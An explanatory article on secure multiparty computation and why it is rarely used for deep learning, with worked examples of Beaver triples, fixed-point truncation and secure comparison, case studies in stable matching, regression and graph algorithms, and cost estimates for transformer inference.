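# Why secure multiparty computation has seen little use in deep learning

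## What is secure multiparty computation, and what was said about it and deep learning in 2018?

Secure multiparty computation (MPC) is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their private inputs without learning anything except the agreed output. The parties are organisations or machines that do not fully trust each other, such as two hospitals, or a bank and a cloud provider. Andrew Yao introduced the idea in the early 1980s, and it remained mostly theoretical for about twenty years. The first notable general-purpose system, Fairplay, appeared in 2004 and took over seven seconds to find the median of two sorted lists of ten numbers each. Protocols have since become more than 100,000 times faster.

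Engineers seldom train or run large neural networks under MPC, and much of the reason is how the protocols do arithmetic. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, otherwise seems a natural use for MPC, because the data are often medical or financial and the finished network is often a trade secret.

In Yao's toy example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing anything else about their wealth. If the first owns x₁ and the second x₂, the function they need to compute outputs a single bit, the answer to "is x₁ ≤ x₂?". A friend they both trusted could hear the two figures in confidence and announce the bit, but MPC lets them compute it without such a friend. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines security by this comparison: a protocol is secure if anything an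 attacker can achieve against the real exchange of messages, an attacker could also achieve in an imaginary world where a perfectly trusted party does the computing. The definition doesn't protect what the output itself reveals. If two people compute the average of their salaries, each can work out the other's salary from the result, whatever protocol they use.

### Arithmetic on shares

Secret sharing splits a value into random-looking pieces, called shares, that reveal it only when combined. In the additive version, the shares add up to the secret. For example, in whole-number arithmetic modulo 100, 107 counts as 7 (real systems use a far larger modulus). To share 7 between parties A and B, its owner draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 62, and gives it to A. B gets 45, because 62 + 45 = 107. Neither party learns anything about the secret from its own share. B's 45, for instance, is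 compatible with every possible secret, depending on what A holds. With more parties, the owner makes more shares, and combining all but one of them still reveals nothing.

Addition on shares is local, meaning it needs no messages. Suppose the parties also hold the number 5, as 81 and 24. A adds 62 and 81 and gets 43; B adds 45 and 24 and gets 69. The two results add up to 112, which reduces to 12, or 7 + 5. Multiplying a secret by a public constant is also local, because each party multiplies its own share by the constant.

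Multiplying two secrets is harder. Written out in shares, the product is (x_A + x_B)(y_A + y_B), which contains the cross terms x_A·y_B and x_B·y_A. Each cross term combines a number that only A has with a number that only B has, and handing either number over would expose a secret. Beaver (1992), in *Efficient Multiparty Protocols Using Circuit Randomization*, found a way round this that private machine learning still relies on. In advance, the parties obtain shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, a set now known as a Beaver triple. When they come to multiply x by y, they compute shares of d = x − a and e = y − b and open both, which means that they announce their shares and add them up. The rest is algebra:

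xy = (d + a)(e + b) = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

The parties hold shares of a, b and c, and d and e are now public, so every term on the right is a shared number, a public number, or a shared number times a public one. The parties can compute all of it locally.

Here is the multiplication of 7 by 5 with the triple (3, 4, 12), modulo 100:

| Quantity | Value | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 62 | 45 |
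| y | 5 | 81 | 24 |
| a | 3 | 90 | 13 |
| b | 4 | 27 | 77 |
| c = ab | 12 | 58 | 54 |
| d = x − a, opened | 4 | 72 | 32 |
| e = y − b, opened | 1 | 54 | 47 |
| xy | 35 | 60 | 75 |

Both parties see d = 4 and e = 1, which are 7 − 3 and 5 − 4, but neither sees the 7, the 5 or any number in the triple. In plain numbers, the formula gives 12 + 4×4 + 1×3 + 4×1 = 35. Using its shares, A computes 58 + 4×27 + 1×90 + 4×1 = 260, which is 60 modulo 100, and B computes 54 + 4×77 + 1×13 = 375, which is 75. Only A adds the last term, d·e, because it would otherwise count twice. The sum of 60 and 75 is 135, which is 35 modulo 100. The parties now hold shares of the product that they can use in the next operation, and they combine them only if the product is the output they agreed to learn.

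The opened 4 reveals nothing about x, because a was random and every possible x matches some value of a. But the parties can use a only once, because if they masked a second secret with it, the difference between the two opened numbers would equal the difference between the two secrets. So each multiplication uses up one triple.

Beaver wanted to reduce the number of rounds, where a round is one exchange of messages that all parties must wait for before they can go on. If sharing the inputs takes S rounds, one multiplication takes M rounds, and the longest chain of operations has length D, then earlier protocols needed S + D·M + 1 rounds and the new one needed S + M + D. With a chain of 100 steps and five rounds per multiplication, that is roughly 100 rounds instead of 500. Multiplications that do not depend on one another can open their masked values in the same round, and additions need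 no rounds. The number of rounds therefore grows with the longest chain of dependent multiplications, while the amount of data sent grows with the total number of multiplications. Both are high for a deep network, which has a long chain and an enormous number of multiplications.

### Three related techniques

Yao's general method, the garbled circuit, works on bits. The parties first write their function as a Boolean circuit, made of simple gates such as AND and XOR. One party picks two random keys for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1, and encrypts each gate's four-row truth table so that any pair of input keys decrypts exactly one row, which contains the key for the gate's output wire. The other party receives the encrypted tables and one key per input wire, and works through the circuit gate by gate without knowing which keys mean 0 and which mean 1. It needs the keys that match its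 own input bits, but the first party must not learn those bits. They therefore use oblivious transfer (OT), in which the sender offers two messages and the receiver gets only the one it chooses, without the sender learning which. The number of rounds stays constant however deep the circuit is, which, as Evans and colleagues point out, avoids the delay that deep circuits cause in other protocols. But the parties must transmit encrypted tables for the gates (later refinements exempt XOR), and even one multiplication of two ordinary integers takes a great many gates.

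Function secret sharing (FSS) works like ordinary secret sharing but splits a function instead of a value. *Function Secret Sharing*, by Boyle, Gilboa and Ishai, defines it as a set of keys describing functions that add up to the original function f, where any incomplete set of the keys hides f. For neural networks, the function is typically a comparison, such as "is x negative?". *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Beforehand, a trusted helper draws a random mask r and makes two keys for a version of the function shifted by r. Later, the two parties open x + r, meaning they reveal it to each other, which reveals nothing about x. Each party then evaluates its own key on that number, and the two results are shares of the answer. In an example from *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction*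 (2026), the secret is 5 and the mask is 100, so the two servers open 105. Each comparison needs only one opening, so the parties communicate very little during a query, but the keys are large and can be used for only one query. A query of 128 tokens (word fragments) to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, uses 17.1 GB of keys, and a query to the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2-7B uses 256 GB.

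Homomorphic encryption (HE) is related to MPC but uses a single server. A client encrypts its data, the server computes on the data without decrypting them, and the client decrypts the result. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) can do this for any function. Craig Gentry proposed the first FHE scheme in 2009, some thirty years after other cryptographers had set the goal. In *Private Deep Learning with MPC*, a tutorial for programmers, Dahl (2017) explained that HE requires much more computation than MPC but much less interaction. In 2018 Evans and colleagues judged the best FHE software to be thousands of times slower than MPC in typical settings, but added that the ranking could change because it depends on the relative costs of bandwidth and computing. Many systems for neural networks now combine HE and MPC.

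### Whom the parties must trust

A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. In the worked example, a malicious A could announce 73 instead of 72 when the parties open d. Both would then continue with d = 5 and get 40 as the product, and B could not detect the error. Protocols that withstand malicious parties attach extra data to the shares, or add other checks, to detect false announcements, which requires more computation and traffic. Even then, a cheating party can often take the result and quit before the others receive it. Evans and colleagues concede that reading one's own messages hardly looks like an attack, but they defend the semi-honest model as a base for building stronger protocols. They also think it suits partners who trust each other's conduct today but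 worry that someone may later break into the other's storage.

The simplest way to make the triples and FSS keys is to have a trusted helper, called a dealer, generate them randomly for the parties. *ARIANN* (2020) describes a system for private deep learning built on FSS, in which the dealer hands out keys in advance and then takes no further part. The dealer doesn't know which computation the parties plan to run, but it must not collude with either of them. In the worked example, a dealer who knows that a was 3 and learns from A that the opened d was 4 can work out that x is 7. *ARIANN* proposes choosing an institution with a reputation to lose as the dealer, and adding a spot check in which the parties open and verify some of the keys and use the rest. Parties who can't find such an institution can generate the material between themselves with an interactive protocol, but this is usually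 much less efficient.

This work happens in the preprocessing phase, before anyone knows the inputs. The online phase begins once the inputs are available. The work can be done early because the triples don't depend on the data they will later mask. Beaver called the stock of triples a "one-time table", after the one-time pad, and the parties can prepare it knowing only how many multiplications the function needs. A benchmark that reports only online time can therefore make a system look fast while leaving out the gigabytes that the parties exchanged beforehand.

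### What a neural network asks of a protocol

A neural network is a chain of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input numbers by a table of adjustable numbers, the weights, adds constants, and puts each result through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Inference runs data through all the layers to get a prediction. Training adjusts the weights. In each training step, the network processes a batch of examples, and a loss function measures how wrong its predictions are. Back-propagation then works from the last layer to the first to compute the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. The step ends by changing each weight w to w − ηg, where g is the gradient for that weight and η is a small number called the learning rate. Training repeats such steps many thousands of times. Most of this work is addition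 and multiplication, which can be done on shares. But ReLU is a comparison, which no combination of additions and multiplications by constants can express.

### The survey of 2018

*No Peek*, a 2018 survey by Vepakomma, Swedish and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers ways to train or run a network without giving a server the raw data. Most of it concerns methods not based on cryptography, such as federated learning, in which clients train copies of the network on their own data and send back only the changes to its weights.

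Vepakomma and colleagues give MPC three short paragraphs. They name four existing software frameworks and three kinds of problem that researchers had studied with them: stable matching, linear systems and parallel graph algorithms. They write that there is "not much work done at intersection of MPC with deep learning". They report that specialised hardware for MPC was under development, and they call for work to close the gap between MPC frameworks and distributed deep learning, but they do not say what caused the gap. They also give no figure for the resources MPC needs, though they report that HE needs 10 GB of memory for logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 1 MB of data.

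The remark fits poorly with a table in the same survey, which sorts published work by learning method and type of protection. The table has four entries for neural networks with OT or garbled circuits: one from 2007; SecureML, which trains models on data shared between two servers; DeepSecure, which evaluates networks as garbled circuits; and Chameleon, which mixes several protocols. Gazelle is listed under HE, although it uses garbled circuits for the nonlinear steps. MiniONN is in the bibliography but not in the table. The bibliography also gives SecureML DeepSecure's author list, an error that suggests little attention to this area.

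Outside research papers, Dahl had published code in April 2017 that trains a very small network on data split among three parties, with the forward pass, back-propagation and weight update all done on shares. A two-layer network learned to pick out the first bit of a three-bit input. A three-layer network, set a slightly harder task, failed within 100 iterations, when its error jumped from about 0.5 to more than 10²². The cause was the polynomial that Dahl had used in place of the sigmoid, a nonlinear function, so that the parties could compute it by addition and multiplication. The polynomial was accurate only near zero. With a better-fitted one, the network trained for 10,000 iterations and got seven of eight predictions right. Dahl said that calling this work "deep learning" was a massive exaggeration.

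So the survey's remark, read literally, understated the field's progress. It is more accurate as a description of large-scale training, which seems to be what was meant. The survey's table has no entry for MPC combined with large-batch training, which it describes as popular in data centres, and its only entry for MPC with federated learning is a protocol for adding up the clients' updates. Evans and colleagues took a similar view in the same year. They thought it infeasible to train on large private data sets with a generic protocol among many parties, and saw more promise in custom protocols, such as SecureML's, and in hybrids of MPC and HE. Broadly, in 2018 there were a few working prototypes for modest networks, and almost nothing connected MPC to the systems on which engineers trained large ones.

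The survey rated split learning, in which the client computes the first layers of a network and the server computes the rest, above its rivals on most counts. Several of the survey's five authors had developed split learning, and the measurements in its favour came from an earlier paper by two of them. The survey's remark about MPC may still be right, but it was made in passing by people mainly interested in another method.

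### Research and use since then

The remark has long been out of date as a description of research. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) covers 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026 and built on MPC, HE or both. All 62 are for inference only, and only on transformers, the family of networks that underlies today's language models.

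Use has not kept pace. The largest model that Das and colleagues found under conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion parameters, while commercial models exceed a trillion. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025), who measured a range of MPC protocols, write that adoption in real applications of any kind "remains limited by high costs", and they also blame a lack of guidance on which protocol suits which task. Evans and colleagues had noticed that early adopters turned to MPC when law or mistrust would otherwise have stopped them from pooling data at all. These organisations rarely used it to add privacy to a service that already worked without it, as commercial language models do.

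Existing deployments mostly compute something much simpler than a neural network. *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, an announcement from Divvi Up, a service that privately collects software usage statistics, describes earlier real-world deployments as "vanishingly rare". Divvi Up offers sums, counts and histograms, which consist almost entirely of additions, the one operation the parties can do without communicating.

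## Why did stable matching, linear systems and graph algorithms suit MPC?

The three problems that Vepakomma and colleagues named in 2018 are much harder than the sums and counts that Divvi Up offers. All three require comparing or multiplying secret numbers, in some cases many millions of times. Researchers still ran all three on inputs of realistic size, mainly by redesigning the algorithms.

The redesign was necessary because parties in an MPC protocol can't look at a secret to decide what to do next. An ordinary program that reaches an "if" runs only one branch. Under MPC, the choice of branch would reveal something about the secret, so the parties must run both branches and keep the right result without knowing which it was. Similarly, if a program looks up entry i in a table, and i depends on secret data, the parties must not find out which entry they fetched. Cryptographers call an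 algorithm data-oblivious if its sequence of steps and memory accesses is the same for all inputs of a given size, or at least reveals nothing about them.

### Stable matching

Stable matching pairs the members of two groups, such as new doctors and hospitals, using the rankings that each side submits. A matching is stable if no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In 1962 David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists for two groups of equal size and gave a procedure for finding one. In the simplest case, every hospital has one place. Each unmatched doctor proposes to the first hospital on their list. A hospital with no candidate accepts provisionally. A hospital that already has one keeps whichever doctor it ranks higher and rejects the other, who proposes to the next hospital on their list. With n doctors and n hospitals,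 the procedure needs at most n² proposals.

Suppose two parties run this procedure on secret-shared rankings and see only which memory location the program reads next. When the program returns to doctor 7's list, they can infer that a hospital has just rejected doctor 7. From the position it reads in the list, they can also tell how many hospitals have rejected doctor 7 so far.

The simplest way to hide which rankings are being looked up is to read the whole table for every lookup. For n pairs, that means n² lookups in a table of n² entries, or about 69 billion reads for 512 pairs. Oblivious RAM (ORAM) is a general method that takes less computation. It keeps reshuffling the stored data so that the locations read reveal nothing. But even with ORAM, the best earlier implementation took over 33 hours to match 512 pairs.

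In *Secure Stable Matching at Scale*, Doerner, Evans and shelat (2016) noticed that the procedure reads each doctor's list in order and never reads an entry twice. Their protocol therefore shuffles all the lists together once, in an order that neither party knows. Each entry contains the hidden new location of the next entry from the same list. To read an entry, the parties open its location and see only a random position they haven't visited before. The number of proposals could also reveal something about the rankings, so the protocol always performs the maximum of n². Once everyone has a match, it uses the remaining steps to read dummy entries mixed in with the real ones. The parties still need ORAM to store each hospital's current candidate, but for a table of n entries instead of n². Matching 512 pairs took under 48 minutes on the same hardware as before.

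The team then simulated the match that assigns US medical graduates to residency programmes. The match uses a related algorithm in which programmes have several places and applicants rank only a few programmes. The organisers don't release the rankings, so Doerner and colleagues generated random ones for 35,476 applicants and 4,836 programmes, the numbers for 2016. Two rented machines in one data centre finished in 18.2 hours for less than $16. They evaluated a garbled circuit of 227 billion gates, not counting XOR gates.

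The simulation did not let couples link their rankings, an important feature of the real match. If a couple displaces other applicants and later loses its own places, the real algorithm lets those applicants start again from the top of their lists. The shuffled lists can't support this because the parties may read each entry only once. Restarting also removes the fixed limit on the number of rounds, so a straightforward secure version would reveal how many rounds the match took.

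### Linear systems

Linear regression predicts a number, such as a patient's risk of a disease, as a weighted sum of features such as age and weight. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large weights, which usually improves predictions for new cases. With d features, the best weights β are the solution of d linear equations in d unknowns:

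Aβ = b, where A = Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI and b = Σ yᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the column of features in record i, yᵢ is the number to predict, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and I is the identity matrix. The product xᵢxᵢᵀ is a d × d table of the products of each pair of features in the record. With 20 features, A has 400 entries and b has 20, whether the data cover a thousand people or 100 million.

Nikolaenko, Weinsberg and colleagues built their system around this fact in *Privacy-Preserving Ridge Regression on Hundreds of Millions of Records* (2013). Each person multiplies out their own record in the clear, encrypts the resulting table with a form of HE that allows only addition, and sends it to a server, which adds up the tables. The server and a second party, which must not collude with it, then solve the equations in a garbled circuit. The time spent adding grows in proportion to the number of records,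 but addition is fast and requires no interaction. Solving the equations requires multiplications, divisions and square roots on secret values, and the time this takes depends on the number of features, not the number of records.

With 10 million records of 20 features, the additions took 52 minutes. Nikolaenko and colleagues put the garbled-circuit time for the same additions at more than three days. For 100 million records, their method took 8.75 hours. On public data sets with 20 features, the garbled circuit for solving the equations typically ran in about two minutes, although both parties were on one server, with no network delay.

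They solved the equations with Cholesky decomposition because it performs the same operations in the same order for every matrix of a given size. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in schools, usually compares entries to decide which row to use next, so its steps depend on the data. The number of gates in the Cholesky circuit grows with the cube of the number of features, so doubling the features makes the circuit about eight times larger.

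The owners can do less of the work separately when they hold different features of the same people, for example when one agency has medical records and another has tax records. Some entries of A then combine a medical feature with a tax feature, and the agencies must multiply these securely for every person. Gascón, Schoppmann and colleagues (2017) timed this case with 100 features and two owners in *Privacy-Preserving Distributed Linear Regression on High-Dimensional Data*. Computing A and b by oblivious transfer took 42 minutes for 50,000 records and over seven hours for 500,000. With a dealer, the times fell to 25 seconds and under five minutes. The joint work therefore depends mainly on the number of features only if each owner holds complete records, or if a dealer speeds up the multiplications.

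The amount of computation needed to solve the equations doesn't depend on the number of records. For problems with many features, Gascón and colleagues replaced Cholesky decomposition with conjugate gradient descent, which improves an approximate solution step by step. The parties run a fixed number of steps, rather than stopping when the answer is good enough as ordinary programs do. With 500 features, 15 steps took less than 4.5 hours, while Cholesky took more than 24 hours.

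The parties store real numbers in fixed-point form, multiplying each by a power of two and rounding it to an integer. The textbook algorithm converged slowly with these numbers, so the team also changed it to rescale some of them at every step. On nine public data sets, the 64-bit version's prediction error was at most 0.2% higher than that of an ordinary program.

### Graph algorithms

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges, such as people and the friendships between them. *GraphSC* (Nayak, Wang and colleagues, 2015) adapted a programming style from Pregel and GraphLab, two systems for processing large graphs on many machines. Programs in this style repeat three operations. Scatter passes data from each vertex to its edges, Gather combines the data on the edges that lead to each vertex, and Apply updates the vertices. For example, in PageRank, which scores web pages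 by the links they receive, Scatter divides each page's score among its outgoing links, Gather adds up the amounts on its incoming links, and Apply turns the total into a new score.

On ordinary machines, these operations would reveal the graph's structure even if the data were encrypted. The number of times a program reads a vertex reveals how many neighbours it has, and the messages between machines reveal which vertices are connected. GraphSC avoids this by storing vertices and edges in a single list of entries that look alike. For Scatter, the parties sort the list so that each vertex comes just before its outgoing edges, then go through it once, copying the most recent vertex's data to each edge. For Gather, they sort the list again so that each vertex comes just after its incoming edges, then add up the edge data in a single pass. The sorting method compares the same pairs of positions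 whatever they contain. The parties learn only the total number of vertices and edges.

GraphSC keeps all processors working at once, whereas a pass from one end of the list to the other would leave most of them idle. It combines results over stretches of two entries, then four, then eight, so a list of a million entries takes about 20 steps. In theory, hiding the graph multiplies the work only by the logarithm of the number of vertices.

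The measured times are much less encouraging. On 32 processors, one iteration of PageRank took 20 seconds for a graph with about 4,000 vertices and edges, and 15.5 minutes for one with about 128,000. The largest experiment used matrix factorisation, a method of predicting which films people will like, on a million real ratings. A single iteration took 13 hours on seven machines with 128 processors. Nayak and colleagues estimate that a useful result would need about 20 iterations, or 11 days.

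They also ran a smaller factorisation and found GraphSC 200,000 to 500,000 times slower than GraphLab, which used the same number of processors on unprotected data. They expected the encryption instructions built into modern processors to make GraphSC 20 times faster, which would still leave it at least 10,000 times slower than GraphLab. *Secure parallel computation on national scale volumes of data* (Mazloom, Le and colleagues, 2020) improved on these results and reports a 320-fold reduction in running time. This was partly because the servers were allowed to learn a limited amount of noisy information about the inputs. *Graphiti* (Koti, Kukkala and colleagues, 2024) presents a more scalable framework that hides both the graph and its data.

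### What made these problems suitable

These figures show that MPC was not fast on the three problems. The problems suited it for other reasons, and only some of those apply to neural networks.

All three problems could be solved by a fixed algorithm with a bounded number of steps, though only after considerable redesign, and the couples rule shows how a small complication can break such an algorithm. Neural networks also suit this approach because a typical network applies the same operations in the same order to every input. It therefore needs little of the machinery that Doerner and colleagues used to hide memory accesses. Nayak and colleagues list back-propagation among the algorithms that GraphSC can express, although they did not test it.

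Regression is the best example of a problem that needs only a small joint computation. Additions, which take little compute, reduce 100 million records to 420 numbers before the difficult part begins. This works because the model is linear. A neural network's training data has no comparable summary, because the gradient depends on the current weights in a way that changes with every step, so the parties must keep returning to the records. Matrix factorisation also requires them to keep returning to the records, which is why its running time grows from 13 hours to 11 days.

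**People need the result only once, or rarely.** Waiting eighteen hours is acceptable for an annual match, but not for a chatbot's reply.

A slowdown of 100,000 times may not matter when data owners cannot pool their data and would otherwise get no result. The residency match fits this condition poorly because a trusted clearing house already runs it, which may be one reason a $16 computation did not replace the existing arrangement.

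### Systems in actual use

None of the experiments above was a deployment. Talviste, of the Estonian company Cybernetica, surveyed MPC applications that had worked on real data and left out prototypes that used generated or public data. That criterion would exclude the simulated residency match and the experiment on film ratings.

Talviste's survey begins with a January 2008 auction of Danish sugar beet contracts. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live?* calls it the first large-scale practical application of MPC. Several thousand farmers held contracts to supply Danisco, the only sugar producer in Denmark, and needed a way to trade them. They used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers state how much they would trade at various prices. All trade takes place at the price where supply and demand are closest. In an example in ERCIM News' *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, that price is 199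 kroner, at which buyers want 2,349 tons and sellers offer 2,057.

According to Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008), three networked PCs computed the price from about 2,400 bids without decrypting them. Danisco, the growers' association and the research project ran the protocol together. Partisia's *World's first commercial use of multi party computation*, an account from a company whose chief executive worked on the auction, describes why no one could act as auctioneer alone. The farmers did not fully trust each other, Danisco wanted some control because the contracts could serve as security for debts, and an outside consultant would have been a single point of failure. The computation also suited MPC because it used additions to total the bids and a modest number of comparisons to find the price, and the parties needed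 the answer once.

In 2017, the Boston Women's Workforce Council used MPC to compute pay statistics for 166,705 employees at 114 companies, which would not hand over their raw data. This computation also suited MPC and was even simpler, because pay statistics are mostly sums.

Other uses fit this pattern less well. Google uses MPC to count how many people who saw an advertisement later bought the product, without exchanging customer lists with the advertiser. A new count is useful for each campaign, so this is not a one-off calculation. Some companies split a cryptographic key among several machines, which sign messages together so that a thief would have to break into more than one. A single organisation owns all the data in this case, and it may need signatures constantly. Both uses work because each joint computation is small and specialised. The size of the computation seems to matter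 more than how often people need it or how many owners the data has.

### A match and a transformer compared

By that measure, even a small transformer is a large problem. In the simulated residency match, each of 35,476 applicants could rank up to 15 programmes, and the protocol compared each proposal with up to 12 places. To hide the real numbers, it always performed the maximum:

35,476 × 15 × 12 = 6,385,680 comparisons of rank

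The language model BERT-Base has 12 layers. In each layer, it applies GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, to 3,072 numbers for every token. Each layer also has 12 attention heads, which calculate how much each token should influence every other. This uses softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions and needs one exponential for every pair of tokens. For an input of 128 tokens, the main nonlinear operations are:

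| Operation | Calculation | Number |
|---|---|---|
| GELU | 12 layers × 128 tokens × 3,072 | 4,718,592 |
| Exponentials in softmax | 12 layers × 12 heads × 128 × 128 | 2,359,296 |
| Total | | 7,077,888 |

So a single query of roughly a hundred words involves slightly more nonlinear operations than the main loop of a national match, even without counting the divisions in softmax or the rescaling between layers.

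Running times can differ even when the counts are equal. The main loop of the match used 172.5 billion gates, or about 27,000 per comparison. Comparing two short numbers takes at most a few dozen gates, so nearly all the rest were used to move secret data and hide where it was stored, which BERT-Base hardly needs to do. On the other hand, a GELU or an exponential takes more work than a simple comparison. The two computations differ more in how often they run. The match takes place once a year, while a language model repeats its seven million operations for every query of this length, and training repeats them for every example.

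## What does one layer of a neural network cost on secret-shared data?

The running time of an MPC computation is roughly the sum of three terms:

time ≈ local computation + rounds × network delay + bytes sent ÷ bandwidth

Delay is the time that one exchange of messages takes, however short the messages are. Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the connection can carry. A computation with 1,000 rounds spends 0.8 seconds waiting if the delay is 0.8 milliseconds, and 40 seconds if it is 40 milliseconds. A delay of 40 milliseconds is realistic for distant machines. Tang, Wang and Annavaram (2026), in *LRD-MPC*, measured almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle. Neither faster processors nor more bandwidth would shorten this wait. Jitkrittum, Lukasik and colleagues (2021), in *HD-cos Networks*, break the cost down in much the same way and consider communication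 the bigger bottleneck. They write that an addition or multiplication that normally takes nanoseconds can take milliseconds if the parties have to exchange messages.

Protocol designers can often trade one term for another. Multiplying three secrets with ordinary Beaver triples takes two rounds, because the parties multiply two of them and then multiply the result by the third. Lin, Glani and Luo (2024), in *Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Design via Secure MPC*, extended the triple so that one round is enough. The dealer hands out shares of three random masks and of every product of those masks, and the parties open all three masked secrets at once. But n factors then require 2ⁿ − 1 prepared numbers instead of 3(n − 1), which is 15 instead of 9 for four factors and 1,023 instead of 27 for ten. Lin and colleagues stopped at four factors. Their method cut communication time by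 10 to 20% but increased the data sent for a small transformer by 16%.

### Matrix products

Each token enters a transformer layer as a list of numbers (activations). The layer multiplies them by weight matrices to prepare for attention, computes the attention scores, applies softmax, and uses the resulting proportions to mix information from different tokens. It then multiplies the result by another weight matrix and passes it to the feed-forward part, which consists of two more weight matrices with a GELU between them. LayerNorm, which rescales each token's activations to a standard range, follows both the attention and feed-forward parts.

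Multiplying an m × n matrix of activations X by an n × o matrix of weights W requires m·n·o multiplications. If the parties used a separate triple for each one, they would open 2·m·n·o masked numbers. This is wasteful because they would mask each activation o times and each weight m times, once for each multiplication that uses it.

A matrix triple masks each number only once. The dealer draws a random matrix A the size of X and a random matrix B the size of W, and shares A, B and their product C = AB. The parties open E = X − A and U = W − B. Then:

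XW = (E + A)(U + B) = EU + EB + AU + C

This is Beaver's formula with matrices in place of numbers, except that the order of the factors now matters. Each party multiplies the public E by its share of B and its share of A by the public U, then adds both products to its share of C. One party also adds EU. The parties have opened only m·n + n·o numbers, in a single round. (The procedure in *LRD-MPC* opens this many, although the paper's abstract puts the traffic at m·n·o elements.) Local work also grows, because the formula requires three matrix products instead of the one in ordinary computation.

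For example, a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix has 16.8 million entries. At 64 bits each, a party sends 134 MB to open the matrix in masked form, while one token's 4,096 activations take only 32 KB. If the weights stay fixed, as they do in inference, the parties can open U once and keep it. They then need a fresh A and a matching C for each query, but they can safely reuse the mask B because it hides the same W each time. For a query of 128 tokens, each party therefore sends 4.2 MB to carry out more than two billion multiplications, compared with 34 GB if each multiplication used its own triple.

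The method also works for convolutions, the main operation in image networks. It reduces the work less in attention, which multiplies one matrix of activations by another. Both matrices depend on the input, so the parties must mask and open both every time.

Looking up a word can take more work than a matrix product. A language model begins by fetching a list of numbers for each word from a large table. As in stable matching, the parties can't read the row they need without revealing which one it is. CrypTen, Facebook's software for running neural networks under MPC, instead multiplies the whole table by a secret vector of word counts (Knott et al., 2021). In a simple review classifier with a table of 519,820 words, this step accounted for most of the computational overhead.

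### Fractions and truncation

Shares are integers, but activations and weights are mostly fractions, so CrypTen uses the fixed-point form described earlier, with a scale of 2¹⁶, or 65,536. The number 1.5 becomes 98,304 and 2 becomes 131,072. Multiplying these gives 3 × 2³², but 3 should be represented as 3 × 2¹⁶. The parties have to divide the product by 2¹⁶ to restore the scale, which is called truncation. In a matrix product, they can add up the terms first and truncate each output once.

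Two parties can truncate without exchanging messages if each divides its own share. This nearly always works, provided that they treat shares in the upper half of the range as negative numbers. With a modulus of 100, shares then run from −50 to 49. Suppose the parties want to divide a secret 20 by 10:

| Shares of 20 | Ordinary sum | Each share divided by 10 and rounded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
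| 37 and −17 | 20 | 4 and −2 | 2 |
| −42 and −38 | −80, which equals 20 modulo 100 | −4 and −4 | −8 |

In the second row, the ordinary sum is 100 less than the secret. That doesn't matter before the division, because 100 counts as zero. The division shrinks the difference to 10, which doesn't count as zero, so the answer is wrong by 10.

With two parties, the probability of such a failure is x/Q, where x is the encoded secret and Q the modulus, which gives one in five in the example. CrypTen's modulus is 2⁶⁴, so the product above fails only about once in 1.4 billion times, but the parties then get roughly minus 4.3 billion instead of 3. A 128-token query to BERT-Base involves about 14 million truncations for its matrix products alone. If all of these products were around 3, roughly one query in a hundred would contain such an error. Each bit of precision given up makes failures four times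 rarer but also makes the rounding coarser.

Knott and colleagues write that many two-party systems treat the risk as negligible, but that it grows rapidly with three or more parties. In that case, CrypTen uses an extra round to count how many times the shares have wrapped around the modulus. A small chance of error remains because CrypTen skips one resource-intensive comparison in that calculation. These errors are hard to debug because they may appear only when several parties run the program, and no single party can detect them.

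Tang and colleagues use a different method, in which the parties add a random mask to the number, open the result, truncate it in public and subtract the truncated mask. This also takes one round, however many bits the parties remove. Tang and colleagues cite work that found no errors with this method, even in large models. Other researchers have questioned the security of this type of truncation, and a later proof of its security relies on a modified definition of what the protocol should achieve.

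### Comparing a secret with zero

ReLU requires the parties to compute, in shared form, whether a number is negative. An ordinary processor reads this from a single bit, but neither party's share contains that bit. Suppose again that the modulus is 100 and that 50 to 99 stand for negative numbers. If A holds 62 and B holds 45, the secret is 7. If A still holds 62 but B holds 20, the secret is 82, which stands for −18. The sign depends on the result of adding the two shares, including every carry between digits, so the parties have to do that addition in secret.

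CrypTen does it in four steps:

1. Each party writes its share in binary and secret-shares every bit with the other party. These are shares modulo 2, which combine by XOR.
2. The parties add the two binary numbers with a Boolean circuit. XOR gates are local, but each AND gate uses up a triple and needs a round. Passing the carry along one bit at a time would take about 64 rounds. A carry-lookahead adder combines the carries over blocks of two bits, then four, then eight, and needs only six.
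3. They keep the top bit of the sum, which is the sign.
4. They turn this bit, b, back into arithmetic shares, so that they can multiply it by ordinary numbers. The dealer has given them a random bit r in both kinds of shares. They open z = b XOR r, which reveals nothing about b, and compute b = r + z − 2rz locally.

The last step takes one round, making seven in all. *SecFormer* (2024), which describes a system for running transformers privately, lists the costs of the basic operations for two parties, most of them as implemented in CrypTen:

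| Operation on one secret number | Rounds | Bits sent |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0 | 0 |
| Squaring | 1 | 128 |
| Multiplication by another secret | 1 | 256 |
| Comparison | 7 | 3,456 |
| Exponential | 8 | 1,024 |
| Inverse square root | 9 + 3t | 6,400 |
| Reciprocal | 16 + 2t | 10,368 |

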